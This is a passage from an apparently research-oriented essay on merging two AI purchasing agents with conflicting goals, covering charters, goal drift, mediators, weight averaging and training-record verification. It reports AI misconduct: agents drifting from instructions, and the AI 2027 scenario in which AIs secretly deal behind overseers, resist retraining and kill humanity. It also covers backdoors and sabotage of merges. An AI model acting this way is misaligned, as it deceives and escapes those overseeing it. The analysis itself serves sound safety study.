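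Under the purchasing charter, the shared agent must trade a little of one party's goal for a lot of the other's, at an agreed rate, on every order. No scenario in the study required this, which is an important gap for a merger. The office scenario settles conflicts by rank, but A and B have equal rank. The scheduling scenario gives everyone equal weight, but a time slot either suits a person or does not. Yang and colleagues leave such trade-offs to future work.

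### Keeping to the charter over a long task

A purchasing agent would work through thousands of orders while supplier emails and complaints accumulated in its context. The standard experiment on whether agents keep to their instructions in such conditions uses the same two goals as the running example. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with a prompt telling each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. The agent then came under pressure to pursue the other goal, through news stories and emails from colleagues, but was never ordered to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invested as instructed without this pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

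With a prompt that only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. This would worry A's side. The difference may mean that the models' training inclines them towards the environment, although the pro-environment messages may just have been more persuasive.

A stronger prompt reduced the drift for every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. But the stronger prompt told the agent that it had only one goal and should ignore the other completely. A charter that combines two goals can't include that instruction. It has to keep the agent attentive to emissions without letting an emotional email about emissions change the exchange rate.

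Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 rounds of trading, all but the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift.

Their resistance broke down under other conditions. In one test, a new model took over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted from its goal over 30 rounds of trading, and received the full record of those trades. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal. The effect depended heavily on the setting, according to a smaller version of the experiment in a simulated emergency room. Still, it matters for any shared agent that hands its work from one running copy to the next, because the successor reads its predecessor's record as well as the charter.

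Menon and colleagues also had agents trade for 15 rounds under instructions to maximise profits, then rewrote the original instructions to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode mostly kept maximising profits. Two departments that amend their charter should therefore start a fresh copy of the agent, and should probably not give it the full record of purchases under the old rules. Otherwise the revision may have little effect.

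In a third test, the prompt asked for profits, and an ordinary message directly afterwards asked for low emissions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 followed the prompt in every run. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually followed the message. With such a model, either department could override the charter by writing to the agent. The parties could prevent this by having the agent accept only order forms instead of free text, but they would then lose much of the benefit of using a language model.

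These results cover agents with one goal at a time. An agent that switches to the opposite goal is easy to recognise, but the trading experiments were not designed to detect one that slowly moves from €1 to €0.70 per kilogram. Its purchases would look sensible throughout.

One answer is to have a second agent watch the shared agent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that checking results at the end finds mistakes too late, after the agent has spent much effort. It trains a supervising agent to notice and correct drift during the work, which is difficult because each step away from the goal may look reasonable by itself. If A and B used this method, they would also have to agree on a supervisor or each run their own, and pay for supervision as long as the shared agent runs.

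### When delegation becomes a merger

Delegation and merger differ in how much the parents hand over and whether they can get it back, so delegation can become a merger. If A and B transfer their whole budgets and all their tools to the shared agent, give up any right to take them back, and shut down, they have merged, even though no training has taken place.

The parents would use Freeman's secure joint construction, with a program made up of a model's weights, the charter and the software that runs the model with its tools. Both parents could read the charter, but the weights would be opaque to them even if they had trained the model.

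Two conditions are easy to overlook. First, no outsider may keep control. If the shared agent runs on a developer's servers, that developer can change or withdraw the model, and the agent controls the parents' resources only with the developer's permission. Second, the parents must settle who can amend the charter. If nobody can amend it after the parents have gone, its gaps are permanent, and the scrap-metal problem recurs on every order. If the agent can amend it and its reading of the charter has drifted, it can write that drift into the rules. A committee of people could keep the power to amend, but its members would need the ongoing supervision and bargaining that the parents had hoped to end.

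The charter's best features, that it is easy to revise and that the parties can explain what they meant, thus last only until the handover is complete. This makes a gradual handover attractive. The parties might transfer one category of purchases at a time, keep the remaining accounts themselves, and extend the agent's authority if it interprets the charter as they expected. A patient agent that intended to defect could behave well during the trial period, but an existing model with a prompt is less likely to plan this than an AI that one of the parties built for the purpose.

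### Mediators

An agent can also hand over a single decision and keep the rest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would do this, using a method from game theory. A mediator publishes in advance how it will act, depending on which players delegate to it. Each player may then let it choose on their behalf.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. If you delegate and I don't, the best I can do is defect, and we each get 1. Delegating is never worse than defecting directly, and it is better if the other player delegates too. The mediator works like Dai's construction service, except that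 the players keep their resources.

Tewolde and colleagues ran six models against one another in four games where self-interest leads to a worse result for all players. Without help, the models always defected. The researchers compared mediation with three other devices: repeated play, access to the other player's past record, and contracts under which players pay each other depending on what they do. Mediation and contracts worked best. Repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing. Cooperation under these devices increased when the researchers simulated competition in which models that earned more became more common.

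*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports a similar result in a market simulation, where language-model agents that pursued their own interests earned 29 per cent more in total with mediation than when they could only talk. The prompts of hostile agents were then repeatedly rewritten to make their attacks more effective. The strongest attack, which combined divisive, unverifiable claims with proposals designed as bait, cut total earnings by 13.3 per cent, and the market recovered after each disruption.

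Both studies suggest that today's models recognise the benefit of delegating and will do it without any training in good behaviour. For the purchasing charter, that willingness is the easier half of the problem. The mediator in the prisoner's dilemma has a complete plan that needs no interpretation, whereas a shared agent works from a page of text that doesn't cover every case it meets. Agents might therefore be willing to delegate to it and still be wrong about what it will do.

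### Consensus-1

Both endings of the scenario *AI 2027* include a large-scale handover, in which a powerful American AI and a powerful Chinese one jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1. A scenario isn't evidence that this would work, but this one does show which steps forecasters who have thought hard about the subject expect rival AIs to need.

In the first ending, neither AI shares the goals of the people it works for. The two governments agree to replace both AIs with a common successor that is supposed to care about both countries. The AIs design it together, along with its hardware, and international inspectors watch the old chips being replaced. But the successor serves the goals of the two AIs, and a few months into 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

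In the second ending, the American AI is loyal to its overseers. The Chinese AI secretly offers it a deal, and they divide the resources of space in proportion to their power. They then design Consensus-1 so that enforcing the treaty takes precedence over any later order or attempt to retrain it, and build chips that can run nothing else. They don't need to replace every chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, breaking the treaty would mean fighting a civil war first.

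The idea returned in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026), the AI Futures Project's sequel to its original, with more competitors. In it, three AIs divide space. Deep-2, a Chinese AI, gets 50 per cent. Agent-4, which has escaped from an American company, and Elara-3, which works for the United States, get 25 per cent each.

Consensus-1 needs special chips again, and the AIs expect to wait nearly a year for enough of them. Until then, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining processors. Once Consensus-1 is running, its designers think they have built the deal into its goals, but are "not entirely confident".

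The sequel's author compares Consensus-1 to a government. Each AI would cooperate while it benefited from doing so and defect as soon as it could win alone, so they all submit to something stronger. He tried two other endings before returning to this one, and he doesn't know whether that reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented that the course of events felt a bit too fast and too optimistic.

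Consensus-1 is a merger only in the first ending of *AI 2027*, where it replaces both parents. In the other two stories the parents go on acting, and it enforces a division of property. That is easier than combining goals, because it has to know who owns which part of space but not how to weigh one party's satisfaction against the other's. It is also very different from a prompt on an existing model, because its designers want a commitment that survives later orders and retraining, so they build it into the new AI's goals and chips. The text that the governments sign is a decoy. A readable charter protects a party only if that party knows the agent has no other instructions.

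The main published objection is that the designers might not be able to carry out the plan. Gatlen, in a response to *AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the cooperation in its first ending "seems implausible" between AIs of such unequal power. He accepted that both had reasons to cooperate, and thought it about 70 per cent likely that the weaker one had enough leverage for a deal if bargaining used no resources, but he had doubts about whether they could carry it out.

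If the stronger AI is far more capable, the weaker one can't tell whether the joint design contains a trick. It is like a buyer who can't inspect a used car and so sensibly offers only the price of a bad one. The two AIs also have to work out how to give a successor the intended goals, with two sets of goals instead of one, before their human overseers become suspicious or a rival builds something better. Gatlen expected each AI's values to be so entangled with the rest of its network that extracting them would probably take more than a year.

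The argument about verification seems the strongest. A large difference in power might only change the terms of the deal, as it does in the second ending, but a large difference in understanding means the weaker party can't confirm any terms. In the scenario, both AIs design Consensus-1 to address this, which helps only if the weaker one can follow the stronger one's contributions. The argument about extraction is weaker against a joint successor of the kind Dai described, for which the parties only have to state the compromise.

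Gatlen suggested a contract that avoids combining goals. Suppose open conflict has a 50 per cent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 per cent chance of leaving the stronger one in control, and a 10 per cent chance of leaving the weaker one in control. They could instead hold a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of deleting the weaker AI and a 20 per cent chance of deleting the stronger one, which would double each AI's chance of winning. He conceded that the loser would still have to be made to accept the result, with no stronger third party to enforce it.

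The lottery is attractive for agents without explicit utility functions because nobody has to describe what either agent wants, but it loses the gains from a proper compromise. If the manufacturer tossed a coin and kept only agent A or agent B, the bolts and steel would on average cost €210 and cause 39.5 kg of emissions. The merged agent's choices would cause 20 kg at the same cost.

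## When averaging weights combines goals, and why it usually does not

If agents A and B both started from the same base model, the parties have an option that needs neither a charter nor a further training run. They can build a new network in which every weight is the average of the two matching weights in A and B. With a share *s* for A, the new weights are

θ = s · θ_A + (1 − s) · θ_B

Weight interpolation, which averages the weights of two networks, needs no training examples or grader, so neither side can slant them. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. The method also suits parties who don't trust each other, because each can do the arithmetic on its own computer and confirm that it gets the same file.

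A network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Averaging the weights of a thrifty buyer and a green buyer may produce a buyer that cares about both price and emissions, or a network that can't buy anything. The result depends mostly on how the two original networks were trained.

### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) made the best case for averaging in *Rewarded soups*. They started with a version of LLaMA-7B, Meta's language model with 7 billion weights, that had been trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy with a reward for summaries that cover a text completely and another with a reward for summaries that stay true to it. Then they averaged the two copies' weights in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent.

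The method rests on two working hypotheses. The first, linear connection, is that a mixture of the networks scores at least as well on each reward as the same mixture of their scores. If A's network scores 2 for low cost and B's scores 0, the half-and-half network should score 1 or more. This is a weak requirement, since tossing a coin to decide which network handles each order would also score 1 on average. The second hypothesis, which is much stronger, is that the mixtures reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off, meaning every trade-off in which nobody can improve one score without lowering another.

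Nobody knows the true Pareto-optimal trade-offs for a language model. Rame and colleagues therefore compared their mixtures with networks trained directly on the weighted sum of the two rewards, using one training run for each setting of the shares. They plotted both sets of networks with one reward on each axis and measured the hypervolume, which here is the area between each curve and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On Reuters news articles, the hypervolume was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for direct training. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for direct training.

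Averaging was about 8 per cent worse on one task and 1 per cent better on the other, and it needed only two training runs to produce the whole curve. If the parties later bargained for different shares, they would only have to average the weights again in the new proportions.

The summaries also changed gradually as the second copy's share of the mixture grew. For an article about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the mixture with 40 per cent of the second copy still mentioned nine deaths and the areas that foreign missions had declared off limits. At 80 per cent, the summary mentioned only arrests, deaths and violence, and the second copy alone wrote only that the violence had caused panic and death. The mixtures scored between the two copies on an automatic measure of fluency, so averaging had not damaged the writing.

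These results are weaker evidence for merging agents than they may seem. The summaries were only 16 to 32 tokens long, and the scores came from the same reward models used to train the copies. Of the language tests, only the summaries had two recognisably different goals. Rame and colleagues also tested answers to technical questions, film reviews and conversations with an assistant, but the reward models for those tasks all scored whether a reply was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built. Averaging networks trained on such similar rewards is easier than combining goals such as low cost and low emissions.

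### Why nearby weights average well

Rame and colleagues consider a shared pretrained starting point the main condition for success. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so two networks that started from the same point stay close to each other. Networks trained separately from random starting points are generally not linearly connected.

A network with two weights, whose output is their product, shows why closeness matters. Real networks multiply the weights of successive layers in a similar way.

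| Weights | Output of each parent | Output of the averaged weights | Average of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 1.0 and 1.0 × 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025 | 1.1 |
| 2 × 1 and 1 × 2 | 2 | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 2 |

The parents in the second row are ten times as far apart as those in the first, and the error is a hundred times as large. Rame and colleagues prove more generally that if two networks are close, the output of the averaged weights differs from the average of the outputs by an amount that shrinks with the square of the distance between the networks.

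For language models, this connects weight averaging to the exact combined policy. The network scores every possible next fragment, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging the scores of A and B gives the geometric mean of their probabilities, so a single averaged network can approximate multi-objective decoding, which has to run both parents. The averaged network has the same weakness as that method, because it combines the parents one fragment at a time instead of over whole replies. Shi and colleagues point out that averaging the weights is exactly the same as combining the scores if the parents differ only in the final layer and that layer just multiplies its inputs by weights.

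Averaging weights generally only approximates combining goals. Rame and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of two image-captioning networks scored better than averaging their weights, but took twice as much computation to run.

They also checked whether longer training would pull the parents too far apart. Averaging still worked after they doubled the number of passes over the training data, from two to four for news summaries. But an agent that learns to use tools over long tasks may go through much more reward training than this and end up much further from the base model.

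### Traits as directions

Let δ_A be the change that fine-tuning made to the base model's weights in agent A, and δ_B the change in B. The averaged network is the base model plus s · δ_A + (1 − s) · δ_B, so averaging shrinks each change and adds the two together.

To make such an arrow for a single trait, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on examples that show the trait and another copy on examples that show its opposite, then subtract the second set of weights from the first. The subtraction removes much of what both copies learned that is unrelated to the trait, such as the format of the examples. Adding the arrow to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting the arrow weakens it.

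The manufacturer could make an emissions arrow from two small sets of purchases, one favouring clean offers and the other dirty ones. It would add the arrow to agent A and lengthen it until A paid about €1 to save a kilogram of emissions. In tests with flattery as the trait, arrows made from a narrow set of examples changed models' answers to quite different questions. They often carried over better than the more common technique of adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs. But the exchange rate has to be close to a particular value, while small changes in how much an agent flatters can go unnoticed. The tests for side effects were also narrow, so they might have missed a loss of skill.

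Extending the line between two networks' weights too far produces a network that no longer works. Shi and colleagues extended the line between a helpful network and a harmless one past the helpful end, which gives harmlessness a negative share. With shares of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, the new network still wrote normal sentences. With shares of 3 and −2, it repeated the word "Start" over and over, but combining the two original networks' outputs with those same shares still gave fluent text.

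The parties can also use trait arrows to monitor updates, by measuring whether the change in the weights points in the same direction as the arrow. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In experiments, this identified, with a few exceptions, the updates that had made a model misbehave broadly, without anyone having to find a prompt that brought out the misbehaviour.

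If an update to the purchasing agent points against the emissions arrow, that would be a reason to run the test orders again, because B's side may have lost something that ordinary orders haven't yet shown. But the measure is one rough number, and it can only detect a trait for which somebody has already made an arrow.

### Different weights for the same behaviour

Averaging the weights of two networks that behave identically can produce a network that outputs 0 for every input. For example, a ReLU is a common type of hidden unit that leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs *x* for every *x*. Swapping its two units doesn't change the output, because the network adds their contributions together and the order doesn't matter. But the swap reverses the sign of every weight, so averaging the original and swapped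 weights makes them all 0.

| Network | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Units swapped | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and a language model's layers have thousands of units. Two networks trained from different random starting points will practically never have their units in the same order. Engineers can try to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging, but Rame and colleagues describe the results as moderate so far. A shared base model largely avoids the problem, because both copies inherit the same order and modest fine-tuning is unlikely to change it.

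Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, which add to this difficulty. They contain groups of units called experts, and a router sends each fragment of text to a few of them. The order of the experts is as arbitrary as the order of the units, so engineers would have to match up whole experts and the router's weights as well. If the networks have different sizes, there are no matching weights to average. Rival developers trying to merge their models would usually run into one of these obstacles before the question of goals came up.

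Shi and colleagues give an example of how averaging can fail even when both parents share a base. A language model determines which earlier fragments to attend to by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so a parent with the values 2 and 3 attends to the same fragments as one with −2 and −3. But averaging the two parents' values gives 0 for both the query and the key, so the averaged network loses the attention pattern the parents shared.

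One test of weight averaging used two copies of T5-large, an older Google language model, one tuned for relevant answers and the other for factual ones. At first, averaging the weights did about as well as combining the outputs. Reversing the signs in the last two layers of one copy didn't affect its behaviour, but averaging the weights then did noticeably worse.

Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't reverse signs like this, but a party that wanted to sabotage a merger could, and its network would still pass every test of behaviour. The other party can detect this by subtracting the shared base model's weights from those of the network it receives. Reversed signs or reordered units would show up as very large changes in weights that fine-tuning should barely have moved.

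Averaging adapters can cause a similar problem by accident. An adapter stores the change to a block of weights as the product of two smaller tables of numbers, which saves memory. If the parties average the tables instead of the products, two adapters that make the same change can cancel each other out. Multiplying each adapter's tables together before averaging avoids this.

### Units with thresholds

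Averaging can completely erase one agent's contribution to a unit with a threshold. Suppose a unit in both purchasing agents receives a signal of 1 whenever a supplier's emissions certificate lacks an auditor's signature. The unit multiplies the signal by a weight *w*, subtracts a threshold of 1 and passes on any positive result, so its output for that signal is max(0, w − 1).

Fine-tuning has set *w* to 1.4 in B, so the unit outputs 0.4 and B rejects the certificate. In A, *w* is 0.4 and the unit outputs 0. Averaging the two outputs equally would give 0.2, a weaker warning. Averaging the weights gives *w* = 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the unit outputs 0.

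In this example, the averaged weight is 0.4 plus B's share, so the unit responds only when B's share is above 60 per cent. A share of 50 per cent therefore produces no warning. With 80 per cent, the output is 0.2, whereas averaging the outputs would give 0.32.

A real network spreads a habit like this over many units, some of which would stay above their thresholds, so a complete loss is less likely. The example still matters for goals that are active only in some situations, because losing them hardly affects an average score. Perhaps one order in five hundred comes with an unsigned certificate, and the averaged agent would still get an excellent score by buying bolts and steel correctly on the other 499. A rule such as asking a person before signing a long contract is vulnerable in the same way. The parties therefore have to test such cases separately, and they can only test the ones they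 think of.

### Networks that decide by different cues

Agent A might have learned to take the top line of every price list, while B reads the emissions column. Experiments with image networks suggest that two networks that differ in this way usually can't be averaged. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as planes and cats. For some networks, they added a tiny square to each training picture, positioned to give away the right category. These networks learned to look at the square, while networks trained on plain pictures had to look at the objects.

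Both kinds of network did well on pictures with the square in the right place, but Lubana and colleagues found networks on the straight line between their weights that did much worse than either end. Reordering the units didn't remove the gap. They also found curved paths along which performance stayed good, but finding such a path takes further training on chosen data, so it is not much help to parties who want to average.

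From these and other experiments, they conjecture that if two networks have no straight-line connection, even after reordering, they must use different decision rules. Networks with different rules can still be connected in some cases, mostly theoretical, such as when the rules are about equally simple. They cite similar results for language tasks, where models without a connection relied on different features of the text.

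Another of their experiments is more troubling for a merger. They took networks that had learned to rely on the square and fine-tuned them on 2,500 plain pictures. The figures below are for networks whose original training set had the square in 60 per cent of the pictures. *Square moved* means the square was in a random place, so a network that relies on the object should still do well. *Object replaced* means the square indicated one category and the picture showed another, and the score is how often the network chose the square's category.

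| Training on plain pictures | Plain pictures | Square moved | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium steps | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small steps | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Their own method | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

All three networks performed equally well on pictures without the square, but the ordinarily fine-tuned ones relied on it again when it reappeared. With small or medium steps, they also usually stayed linearly connected to the network they came from. The paper's own method was designed to break that connection. It penalised the network for good performance at points on the straight line between its new and old weights, and trained it to represent pictures with and without the square in the same way.

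Averaging works best when fine-tuning has changed the parents only slightly, but a slightly changed parent may not have learned its goal well enough to follow it outside its training data. If B has really learned to decide by emissions, its weights may be too different from A's to average. The evidence comes from small image networks and an artificial cue, so I wouldn't assume the same holds for language models. Still, a good linear connection between A and B is not enough by itself to reassure B's side about its goal.

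### When the best policy is off the line

Shi and colleagues prove that even when the parents are perfectly trained, there may be no mixture of them that matches the exact combined policy. Their proof uses an example with three possible replies and three parents, each rewarded for a different reply. The reference policy gives each reply a probability of one third, and β, which sets the penalty for moving away from that policy, is 1.

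Each parent is a small network with three hidden units. In the first parent, the weight into the first unit and the weight from that unit to the first reply are both 1, and all other weights are 0. The first reply scores 1 × 1 = 1, and the other two replies score 0. This is the best possible policy for that parent's reward. The other two parents work the same way, each with its own unit and reply.

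Suppose the parties agree on shares of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The target scores are then 0, 1/3 and 2/3, plus any shared constant, since adding a constant to all three doesn't change the probabilities. Mixing the weights in fractions *a*, *b* and *c* that add up to 1 multiplies the weights into and out of each unit by its parent's fraction, so the scores are a², b² and c². To reach the target, *b* would have to be at least √(1/3), about 0.58, and *c* at least √(2/3), about 0.82. These add up to 1.39, more than 1, so no mixture gives the agreed shares.

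Using the agreed shares as the fractions gives the following probabilities.

| Reply | Share of its parent | Exact combined policy | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 23% | 27% |
| Second | 1/3 | 32% | 30% |
| Third | 2/3 | 45% | 42% |

The differences are small, but the parties should know the pattern they follow. Because the goal passes through two layers, a share of one third counts as one ninth. The third parent has twice the second's share, but its score is four times as large.

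The theorem only shows that such networks exist. Real fine-tuned models differ from this example because they start from a capable base model and change it slightly, and in that situation averaging comes close to combining the scores. Whether it comes close enough has to be tested by experiment, and the results vary.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They deliberately stopped training early to see how imperfectly trained parent models behave. They then combined the models in equal shares, both by averaging their weights and by combining their outputs.

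| Model | Helpfulness | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness | 66.74 | 40.81 | 44.43 |
| Tuned for complexity | 65.54 | 40.96 | 44.86 |
| Tuned for verbosity | 63.12 | 40.54 | 44.90 |
| Outputs combined | 67.29 | 41.31 | 45.59 |
| Weights averaged | 65.85 | 39.45 | 41.93 |

The averaged network scored lower than all three parents on complexity and verbosity, so linear connection failed here even though all the parents had the same starting point. These scores come from only 200 prompts, and the gap in complexity is small enough that it could be chance. With a different penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the failure was clearer, and the averaged network scored below every parent on all three goals. On helpfulness, for example, it scored 58.4, while the parents scored between 61.9 and 63.0.

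### Shares and mixing fractions

Even if some mixture matches the target, its fractions may not be the shares the parties agreed on. Rame and colleagues show this for a simplified case in which each side's reward is highest at its own weights and falls with the square of the distance from them. If A's reward falls four times as steeply as B's, the best network for equal shares lies four fifths of the way from B to A. A half-and-half average would give A less than the parties had agreed. In Rame and colleagues' captioning experiment, using the shares as fractions was close to the best choice, but Shi and colleagues warn that the right fractions can depend on the shares in complicated ways.

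Averaging every weight with the same fraction causes a further loss when the two sides depend on different weights. Suppose the network has two weights. A wants both to be 0 and cares ten times as much about the first as about the second. B wants both to be 1 and cares ten times as much about the second as about the first.

| Network | First weight | Second weight | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
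| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Half-and-half average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Best compromise | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The best compromise leaves the first weight almost where A wants it and moves the second almost to where B wants it. Averaging moves every weight by the same fraction, so both sides lose three times as much as they need to. Rame and colleagues derive a limit on this extra loss under the same simplifying assumptions. If the two sides have equal shares and equally strong preferences, and no weight matters more than twice as much to one side as to the other, averaging falls short of the best network by at most about 3 per cent of what either side would lose by switching to the other's weights. When the ratio can be ten, as in the table, the limit is about 17 per cent, which the example reaches.

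They suggest giving each weight its own mixing fraction, based on an estimate of how much each parent network depends on it. Making these estimates for billions of weights is difficult. The method would also give the parties something new to bargain over, since each side gains if the estimates exaggerate how much its own network depends on a weight.

A simpler way to gain influence is to train for longer. Averaging in equal shares halves both sides' weight changes, whatever their sizes, so if A's training moved its weights three times as far from the base model as B's did, A will probably have more influence on the result. This is like a side tripling its rewards, but it is easier to notice because both sides can measure how far each network has moved. Distance is only a rough guide to influence, since a small change in an important weight can matter more than a large change elsewhere.

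### Opposed goals

Rame and colleagues found that averaging weights did best, relative to training on the summed reward, when the two rewards were similar. They scored picture captions with several standard formulas that compare a caption with ones written by people. Tuning for one outlier, METEOR, worsened the scores on the others. When METEOR was one of the two rewards, training on the sum did better than averaging.

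They saw the same thing with a model that generates images. Averaging two networks, each tuned for a different kind of beauty, worked well, and adding a little of the second network to the first even improved the first network's score on its own reward. Then they added a third reward for images that a filter judges safe. Low-quality images tend to pass the filter more easily, so this reward conflicted with the other two, and direct training beat averaging.

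In another of their tests, averaging undid most of what the parents had learned. They took a network that finds objects in pictures and tuned three copies, one each for small, medium and large objects. Tuning for small objects made the network worse at large ones. An equal average of the three copies avoided such losses but also lost most of the gains, performing about as well as the network had before tuning. Direct training on all three goals did no better, so the problem may be the goals rather than averaging.

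If B wanted exactly the reverse of what A wants, returning to the starting point would be correct, because at equal shares their goals would cancel and the target would be the reference policy. The parties would have nothing to gain from such a merger. The important cases are goals that conflict on most orders but not equally strongly, like price and emissions.

In the bolts and steel example, averaging can lead to the right purchases if B's network prefers the clean steel forty times as strongly as the clean bolts. But if B's training only rewarded it for choosing the cleaner offer, regardless of how much cleaner it was, the two preferences may be equally strong. The averaged network would then have the same problem as a network trained on scores normalised within each order.

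As a partial remedy, Rame and colleagues propose training a single network on the sum of all the rewards, tuning a copy of it for each reward, and averaging the copies. The copies would then start closer to the compromise. In their captioning experiment, adding a network trained on the summed reward to the average improved the trade-offs, so averaging the original parents alone had not reached the best ones. For A and B, however, this remedy would require the joint training that averaging was supposed to avoid.

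Parties who still want to try averaging can do it, and check whether it worked, with little computation. They can run both parents on the same few thousand orders, including rare ones such as long contracts and unsigned certificates, and calculate the geometric mean of the parents' probabilities for each next fragment. They can then compare the result with the averaged network's output. If the two differ badly, the parties can go back to running both parents or train a new network to imitate the combination.

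## Checking that the combined agent serves both sides

Before agents A and B shut down, each department has to decide whether to give its budget to the new agent. Neither can easily reverse the decision, because after the handover no agent with a budget will care only about low costs or only about low emissions. Dai expected a single check before the handover to replace all later supervision.

### What joint construction shows about a network

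Suppose the departments use secure joint construction and train a network together on their specification. Both can read the specification and every line of the training code, and keep a copy of every training example. When training ends, each computes a cryptographic hash of the finished weights, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one weight changes. If the purchasing machine later loads a file with the same hash, it is running the network whose training both departments watched.

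The departments now know the exact value of each of the network's billions of weights, but they can't tell from those values how many euros the agent will pay to save a kilogram. Ngo objected in his 2025 discussion with Dai that jointly building a network nobody can interpret leaves the parties with their original problem.

A commenter in that discussion suggested that AIs might find it useful to develop a verifiable way of revealing their internals, and would use it when the other side offered to do the same. The commenter compared this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies alone because a spy could report that no attack was under way if a flock of geese set off the radar. AIs that could reveal their internals would have good reason to, since they could then reach better deals. But this argument is mostly about incentives.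 Even an agent that hides nothing can't show its goals to a partner if neither of them knows how to find goals in a network, and today's methods for finding them are weak.

### Records of the training

Dai also suggested that the two sides could use historical records, including training records, to work out what each AI really wants instead of relying on its own report. This helps only if each side can trust the records about the other.

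*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) defined the problem of "proof of training data", in which a developer hands over a transcript of the data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training, and a verifier checks that the transcript is authentic. The verifier can repeat some of the training steps and compare the results. Results from different chips rarely match exactly, because computers round as they add and chips add numbers in different orders. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out slightly differently depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. The verifier has to distinguish these harmless differences from tampering.

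Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measure the drift in advance by running the declared training on several kinds of chip and recording how far honest runs differ in their gradients, the adjustments to the weights calculated at each step. The company doing the training must commit to its record before it learns which stretches a committee will repeat. The committee rejects any stretch whose gradients differ by more than honest runs do. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, and on a Qwen3 language model the checking added 14.3 per cent to the computation.

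In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) build the record during training. At every update, a program takes compact fingerprints of the weights and the data and adds them to a signed chain, which breaks if anyone edits it later. A false update must either show up in the fingerprint or alter so many weights that repeating a few steps is likely to expose it. For a network of 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Purely cryptographic proofs are much slower. One that Liu and Sharma cite reportedly takes less than a second per update, but for a network of only 10 million weights.

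Repeating a small sample of training steps is more likely to catch a large fraud than a small one. Suppose one party falsified 10 of 10,000 steps. If the other party repeats a random 1 per cent of them, it has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a false one. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to repeat 26 per cent.

These systems don't fully suit a merger. *OVIG* relies on a committee with an honest majority and on a deposit that a cheater loses. Two merging parties have no majority between them, and losing a deposit matters little to a party that gains control of both budgets, so each party would have to repeat steps itself. Checking also requires a record made during training. If agent A's developer didn't keep one, B's side can't get one afterwards.

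Examining only the finished model is not enough. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), a paper on privacy, proves that a trainer can always plant an undetectable backdoor, a hidden response to some secret input, that leaks the training data. Su and colleagues also found that an attacker could change chosen predictions while barely affecting the model's benchmark scores.

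However, a verified record only shows that certain data and code produced a certain file, not that they lead to the agreed exchange rate. A party could bias the joint training through material that both sides had approved, and repeating the steps would still confirm each one.

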